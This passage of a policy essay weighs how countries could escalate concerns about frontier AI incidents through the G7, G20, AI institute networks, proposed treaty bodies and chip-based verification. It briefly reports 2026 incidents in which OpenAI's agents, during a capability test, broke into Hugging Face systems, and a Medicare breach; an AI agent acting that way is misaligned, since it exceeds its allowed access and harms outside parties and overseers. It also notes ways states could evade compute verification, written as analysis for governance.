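The G7 includes the United States, where most frontier developers are based, but not China. It produced the 2023 code of conduct that companies now report on through the OECD. It also has a less well-known network of contact points that could help after an AI incident. Since 1997, police have been able to use this network, which is open to countries outside the group, to ask one another at any hour to preserve electronic evidence. If Australian police had opened an investigation, they could have used such a request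 to stop the deletion of relevant logs in California. Preserving the logs would not by itself have let the police read them.

The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and large developing countries such as India and Brazil. It has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so it can only discuss a concern itself, but it can create lasting institutions. In 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks and coordinates national regulators but cannot give them orders. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. A similar board for AI incidents would be a realistic aim because national authorities would keep their powers, though the United States could still block it.

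The network of national AI institutes has the technical knowledge that these political groups lack. Ten members, including the United States, the EU and Kenya, launched it in November 2024. They compare ways of testing models and have run joint exercises. An institute that finds a dangerous fault can quickly ask the others whether they see it too. China was not a founding member, and most of the institutes cannot force a developer to cooperate.

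A government could sensibly start by having the institutes confirm a fault, then ask the developer's home state to act, and go to the G20 or the Security Council if that state refuses. The earlier steps would give ministers better evidence for the later ones.

### Proposals for a body with real powers

Several researchers have proposed new institutions to do what the UN cannot. Lewis Ho and colleagues set out four models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The first is a commission that would build scientific consensus, which is close to what the UN Scientific Panel now does. The second is a governance organisation that would set standards, help countries follow them and possibly monitor compliance. The third would widen access to AI, and the fourth would carry out safety research.

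In the invented Corvane case, Portugal could ask the governance organisation whether Corvane's testing had met the international standard. The organisation could examine the evidence and publish a finding, but it could demand the company's logs only if its founding treaty allowed it to. Ho and colleagues recognise that it would be hard to persuade the leading countries to join and to keep standards up to date.

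*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, tries to solve the problem of getting countries to participate by proposing an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. It would audit whether a government enforces minimum safety standards on its own developers, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation regulators. Members would pass laws banning imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries the chips and equipment needed to build AI.

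Under this system, Portugal would complain that American regulators had failed to supervise Corvane. The auditors would look for a weakness in the American system, and a single accident might not prove one. If they withdrew the certificate, members would have to cut off imports from the United States. Few governments could do without one of their largest suppliers of software, so the penalty would work much better against small countries than against either home state.

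Haydn Belfield's 2024 paper relies more on chip controls. He proposes an international agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules for frontier AI, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries the agency certifies. These rules could require approval before large training runs and regular reports on data centre use. He also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in one large public-private project.

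Belfield's agency would be well suited to investigating whether a company was secretly training a very large model. Inspectors could look for gaps between chip sales and the reported use of data centres. They could do less to help the hospital in Porto, because Corvane trained its model openly and lawfully, and the fault appeared later in an agent. The chip restrictions would also put most pressure on importers. The United States designs the leading chips but depends on Taiwan to manufacture them and on Dutch machines used in the manufacturing, so its allies would have some influence if they were willing to use it.

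None of these plans gives the victim of an incident a direct way to complain. The hospital would have to persuade the Portuguese government to take up its case, and that government might care more about other business with Washington. A new body could avoid this by accepting reports from anyone and publishing how many it receives about each developer. That would require less authority than inspecting a data centre, and governments could try it before they agreed on the rest.

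## How frontier AI differs from other regulated activities

The older cases suggested five conditions that help a concern lead to action: an agreed trigger, independent information, a mandate that covers the risk, a decision the accused cannot block, and either the home state's consent or a way to apply pressure without it. People who doubt that escalation can work for frontier AI usually make one or more of five claims about why AI fails some of these conditions. Their case is based partly on the technology and partly on recent laws that governments could change.

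### Two governments can block a global decision

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. Both countries have a veto in the UN Security Council, and neither currently accepts outside control of its developers. If this is true, no global body can bind a frontier developer against its home state's wishes.

The premise most open to dispute is the two governments' attitude. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that this attitude follows from their interests. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. McGuire is more pessimistic about China in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects it to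 negotiate in bad faith and would combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls.

The best objection comes from nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union both had vetoes at the UN Security Council, owned most of the world's warheads and distrusted each other, yet they agreed to limit their missiles. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Two rivals that both fear an outcome can sometimes agree more easily than fifty governments with little at stake.

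That agreement came after decades of talks about weapons that inspectors could count. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over AI makes the present talks vulnerable to disputes about intent, access, verification and relative advantage. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends a more modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel".

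The claim is correct about the UN for now, though the situation is no better for nuclear material. It is wrong wherever another authority can apply pressure of its own, as countries did when they closed their airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What access to the EU market can do

The EU can put pressure on any developer with European customers. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues counted this among the EU's strengths. They cited the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to follow EU rules. A company may apply an EU rule worldwide because making one version of a product costs less than making two, and a government may copy the rule into its own law.

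Chatham House doubts that the EU's AI Act has become a model for other countries. Many governments that might have copied it have moved away from strict regulation, or towards other regional bodies and deals with the US or China. Critics also say that the EU regulates an industry in which it has few leading companies. The EU's code of practice is non-binding and contested, so political pressure could weaken it.

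Most of this evidence is about other governments, but a concern about a developer can succeed without them. When the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies answered. That depended on their wanting European customers, not on Brazil or Japan having copied the AI Act. Italy, a much smaller market, had already obtained changes to ChatGPT in about a month.

Market pressure still has limits, because a developer can choose not to release its models in Europe. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty. A company that leaves the market escapes the pressure, but its AI agents can still damage European systems.

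The EU market is therefore the strongest means of influencing frontier AI companies now available to anyone outside their two home states, even if nobody else copies the AI Act. It works best on companies with a lot of European revenue and worst on those that publish their weights for free and earn nothing in Europe.

### Companies hold the evidence

An AI developer has the logs, weights and test results, while outsiders usually see only the effects. Few laws oblige the developer to share this information. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading American and Chinese companies do not currently provide the information that the planned channel between Washington and Beijing would need.

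Governments also have limited means of investigating frontier AI themselves. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US government's main AI testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more authority over its companies, but it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised AI safety body like the American centre.

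Outsiders do sometimes learn of problems first. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. Chatham House suggests that third parties could also watch models through their public interfaces for unusual behaviour, much as financial regulators watch markets before inspecting a firm. But these methods work only if an attack is visible or the public can use the model. They would miss an unreleased model that quietly entered a server during a test, and the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

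The claim is largely true, and it describes the most serious difference between AI and aviation. But aviation shows that the law can change who has the evidence. Airliners carry flight recorders because regulators require them, and the country where an aircraft crashes takes charge of the investigation. Governments could require AI developers to keep agents' logs for a fixed period and give the relevant part to any country where an agent did damage.

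### Why developers ask for reporting rules

Altman and Amodei both asked the Security Council in September for an international system for reporting incidents.

Developers who support a reporting duty may be sincere, because they see the dangers early and have reason to fear a rival that hides them. They may also want to look responsible without giving up much, and hope that a reporting duty will prevent stricter rules, such as licensing. The same person can have both kinds of motive, and outsiders cannot observe either.

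Outsiders can at least compare what companies ask for with what they sign. Six days after the Council meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies joined Trump in signing the White House accord. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord neither requires reports to regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate binding agreements with companies over foreign investment, points out that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, and that they use "will" only to promise regular meetings about standards.

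The White House may have chosen that wording, so the accord does not prove that the companies were insincere. Still, it shows that their public support for reporting has not yet placed any burden on them at home.

Companies' motives matter little once a duty is compulsory and somebody checks compliance, but they matter more while the companies are helping to draft the rules. For example, a definition of "incident" that left out internal tests would suit every developer involved in the drafting.

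### What outsiders can verify

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. Belfield argues that the supply chain for these chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This would help outsiders check an agreement without relying on the developers' word.

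Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding secret sites. They expect monitoring and tracking to remain feasible even if dangerous models come to need less computing power. Finding secret sites gets much harder as they get smaller.

The table combines their description of each size with a rough calculation of how long a site of that size would need to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Sizes are given in Nvidia H100 chips, and the calculation assumes each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

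| Chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size | About a month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Almost ten months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | Almost eight years |

A site near the limit of easy detection could therefore cross the EU's threshold in a month. That limit is uncertain because it rests on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly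 a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

Stricter limits are harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. On the same assumptions, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month while looking much like a supermarket. The draft would move chips into monitored data centres and switch off any whose use inspectors cannot verify, but inspectors would still have to find all the chips.

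Developers and governments could cheat on an AI agreement without a secret site. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer could split one large training run among several small data centres. A government that controls the data centres could also disguise training as ordinary use of finished models.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful, although their paper had not been through formal peer review. They describe six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing:

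- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Governments could start using the last three with relatively little preparation, but they depend on people talking or making mistakes. The technical methods could give stronger assurance, but cheats could probably get around them until engineers develop and test them much further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team including Chinese and American researchers, also concludes that some of the available methods are more developed than others and that they need more testing. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare such methods.

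Governments can therefore expect to find most very large data centres and track most new chips, but they cannot yet be confident that no one is training models in secret.

None of this would have prevented the incidents of 2026. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack could have run in a fully monitored data centre, because a limit on training would not have forbidden anything OpenAI was doing. Some of the technical methods could help afterwards by confirming which model and code the developer had run. An investigator could then check the company's account, which is closer to what Australia needed.

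Governments could also use the concentration of chip-making to promote AI safety, if they agreed to do so. So far they have mostly had other aims. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories promised to cooperate against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. VOA mentions no requirement that chip buyers follow safety rules. Taiwan and the Netherlands, both vital to making the chips, are not among the nine partners.

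### Harm can come before a product exists

Many technology laws start to apply when a company puts a product on the market. But an AI agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, so a concern may arise before any regulator clearly has a mandate. The dispute over the AI Act's testing exemption is about this gap.

Other fields routinely regulate tests. Aviation authorities require permission for test flights, and medicines regulators approve trials before anyone takes an experimental drug. Nuclear safeguards cover research facilities as well as power stations. The International Health Regulations apply to a disease whatever its source, so they cover a leak from a laboratory as well as an infection from a market.

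The gap exists because of how legislators wrote recent laws. They could close it by requiring developers to report any test in which a model affects someone else's systems without permission.

The comparison with aircraft obscures the fact that testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which developers do to protect the public, can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. Rules that made all these tests slow and expensive could lead companies to run fewer of them. Requiring companies to contain tests properly and report escapes would be less likely to discourage testing than requiring prior approval.

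### Capabilities can outrun procedures

A trigger is useful only while it describes the danger. METR, which reviewed the Hugging Face attack, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gives a doubling time of roughly four months. The table compares the four-month figure with how long several procedures took.

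| Procedure | Time taken | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From the second 737 MAX crash to the American grounding | 3 days | Almost none |
| From WHO's first information on COVID-19 to its emergency declaration | 30 days | A quarter |
| From the Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 0.7 |
| From the companies' July briefings to the Commission's formal questions about the incidents | 14 weeks | 0.8 |
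| From the IAEA's 2025 finding on Iran to its referral | 15 months | Almost 4 |
| From the WTO complaint about modified crops to the ruling | 3 years 4 months | 10 |
| From the first public claims about Iran to the Security Council | 3½ years | More than 10 |

These comparisons are rough because METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Even so, if a referral took as long as Iran's first one, the developer would have replaced the model several times before a decision was reached.

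The best objection to the claim that speed sets AI apart is that viruses spread even faster than AI develops. In early 2020, COVID-19 cases doubled within days in many countries. The International Health Regulations could cover a new virus because their test for notification applies to any disease. A rule that developers must report break-ins by their AI agents would also stay relevant as the technology changes.

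Rules based on computing power become outdated much faster, and researchers disagree about whether their thresholds should rise or fall. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they continue to cover only a few leading systems. Koopmanschap and Barten say thresholds must fall, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Each is right for a different aim, since a threshold meant for the leading companies should rise as their systems use more computing power, while one meant to prevent a particular danger has to follow the least computing power needed to create it.

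The claim is a sound warning against fixed treaty limits and any procedure that takes years, but a poor argument against a duty to report.

### Military uses fall outside most rules

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national security, and the UN Scientific Panel's mandate excludes military uses. Someone worried about an AI system that selects targets therefore has few places to take the concern, even though the system's mistakes could be among the most harmful.

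Excluding military uses is not unusual. The Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft but not military ones, and nuclear safeguards do not stop the five recognised nuclear powers from keeping their weapons. Governments can still raise concerns about military AI at the Security Council, which can discuss any threat to peace, and they have spent years negotiating about autonomous weapons.

AI differs from aviation because an army and a bank can use the same model, whereas a fighter jet and an airliner are separate machines. If the model has a fault, a civilian regulator can pursue the bank's case and may never hear of the army's. A developer might also run a risky test under a defence contract to keep it away from ordinary regulators. The EU has some protection against this because the AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company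 that also sells the model to civilians remains within the Act's reach.

Trump and Xi's promise in November to keep humans in charge of military AI is a small step towards filling the gap, but nobody can check whether they keep it. TechRadar reported that the United States was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time, which is unlikely to encourage either country to let the other inspect its military systems.

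### The five claims beside other fields

The table gives a verdict on each claim for frontier AI and asks whether the same problem affects the older fields.

| Claim | Frontier AI | Nuclear material | Disease outbreaks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home states can block action | True at the UN, but not in the EU | Often true at the Security Council | They cannot block a declaration, but can refuse access | No, other countries control their own airspace |
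| The accused holds the evidence | Largely true, though laws could change it | Partly; inspectors have rights, but a state can shut them out | Largely true | Partly; recorders and satellites help |
| Rules miss harm during testing | True of most laws, and fairly easy to fix | No | No | No |
| The technology outruns procedures | True of fixed thresholds and slow referrals, but not of reporting duties | Sometimes, when a referral takes years | Yes, viruses can spread faster than officials act | Rarely |
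| Military uses fall outside the rules | True, and one model can serve both sides | True of the recognised nuclear powers' weapons | No | True |

Frontier AI is unusual because it has all five problems at once. Only the testing problem has no equivalent in the other fields in the table, and it is also the easiest for legislators to solve. The hardest combination to solve is that the companies hold the evidence and their home states can refuse to make them share it.

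### Whether progress needs a crisis

Wilkinson and her Chatham House colleagues think that better summits or clearer principles will not solve such problems, because the main players want different things. They expect rapid progress only when the consequences of doing nothing become unacceptable. A serious AI crisis could speed up decisions, weaken vetoes and make cooperation look necessary. The opportunity would be brief, so governments should prepare for it now.

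The paper's historical examples lend this some support. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks, but the paper stresses that central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. It concludes that a crisis mostly speeds up the use of existing institutions and rarely creates new ones from nothing.

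#### WannaCry and contacts between experts

One parallel to an AI incident is WannaCry, malicious software that attackers used to lock people's files and demand payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of England's National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled appointments. The attack exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web domain.

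Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the early response. Specialists shared information through informal contacts, without waiting for ministers or diplomats. The Chatham House paper concludes that such channels can work outside the limits of national politics. For AI, it proposes building on the network of national AI institutes, giving it teams that can respond quickly to an emergency, and adding private lines between senior officials for decisions that experts cannot take.

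WannaCry also led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks. It changed little internationally because, according to the paper, no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. The paper credits WannaCry with helping states agree that hospitals and other critical infrastructure should not be attacked, but one of its notes says UN experts had developed those norms as early as 2015. Parts of the response were also slow, and some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice came too late.

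A larger problem with applying this lesson to AI is that an informal network of experts can move quickly only if somebody gives it something to examine. Every victim of WannaCry had a copy of the software, so an outsider could take it apart and find its weakness. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held the models and most of the records.

#### Objections to the crisis argument

One of the paper's three main cases, COVID-19, counts against a simple version of its argument. The pandemic was extremely urgent and affected the whole world, yet it led to few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats. The paper attributes this to disputes about the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and governments' readiness to accuse one another.

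A serious AI incident could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the 2008 financial crisis. It would probably start with a model from one country, and the model's developer would have the evidence. If an American model caused damage in China, or a Chinese model caused damage in the United States, the harmed country might suspect an attack. A crisis would probably be most likely to produce lasting rules if it harmed all the major powers equally, but nobody can count on that.

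Progress does not always need a disaster. The paper itself praises the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Negotiators had a draft ready years earlier and used it once enough governments agreed. It therefore makes sense to prepare texts and contacts in advance, whether or not a crisis comes. Rules made in a crisis can also be unfair. After 2008, poorer countries had to live with financial rules they had done little to shape.

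### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches were frightening but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody, and they did not hurt all the major powers equally. They fall well short of the crisis described in the Chatham House paper, so they cannot show whether such a crisis would break the deadlock. They are closer to WannaCry, and can provide evidence of what a smaller shock does.

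The clearest change came at the national level. Australia now plans an AI safety regulator. In the United States, there were inquiries and a voluntary accord over the summer, but no federal law. Lee and Hedlin say the administration's new "Superintelligence Force" is designing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and other AI incidents. The group is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

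EU legislators had already scheduled the AI Office's powers in 2024, before the incidents gave it an early and difficult case. The EU has not changed the testing exemption since then. The incidents therefore changed how the Commission used an existing law, much as one would expect from the crisis argument.

The effect on talks between the United States and China is harder to judge. AI was already on the agenda after the leaders' May summit in Beijing. The Asia Society reported that China announced a new dialogue there as a formal result. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had moved AI to the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. The summer's events may have made an incident channel seem more urgent, but VOA reported in mid-November that the two countries still relied mostly on direct contact between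 senior officials.

At the global level, the incidents led to more discussion but no Security Council decision.

This pattern resembles what followed WannaCry, when there was reform at home but little binding change abroad. It fits the Chatham House argument, but almost any result would, because its supporters can always say that an incident was too small. A fairer test is whether the expert channels worked, and in the Medicare case they did not. Australia belonged to the network of AI institutes, but its institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.
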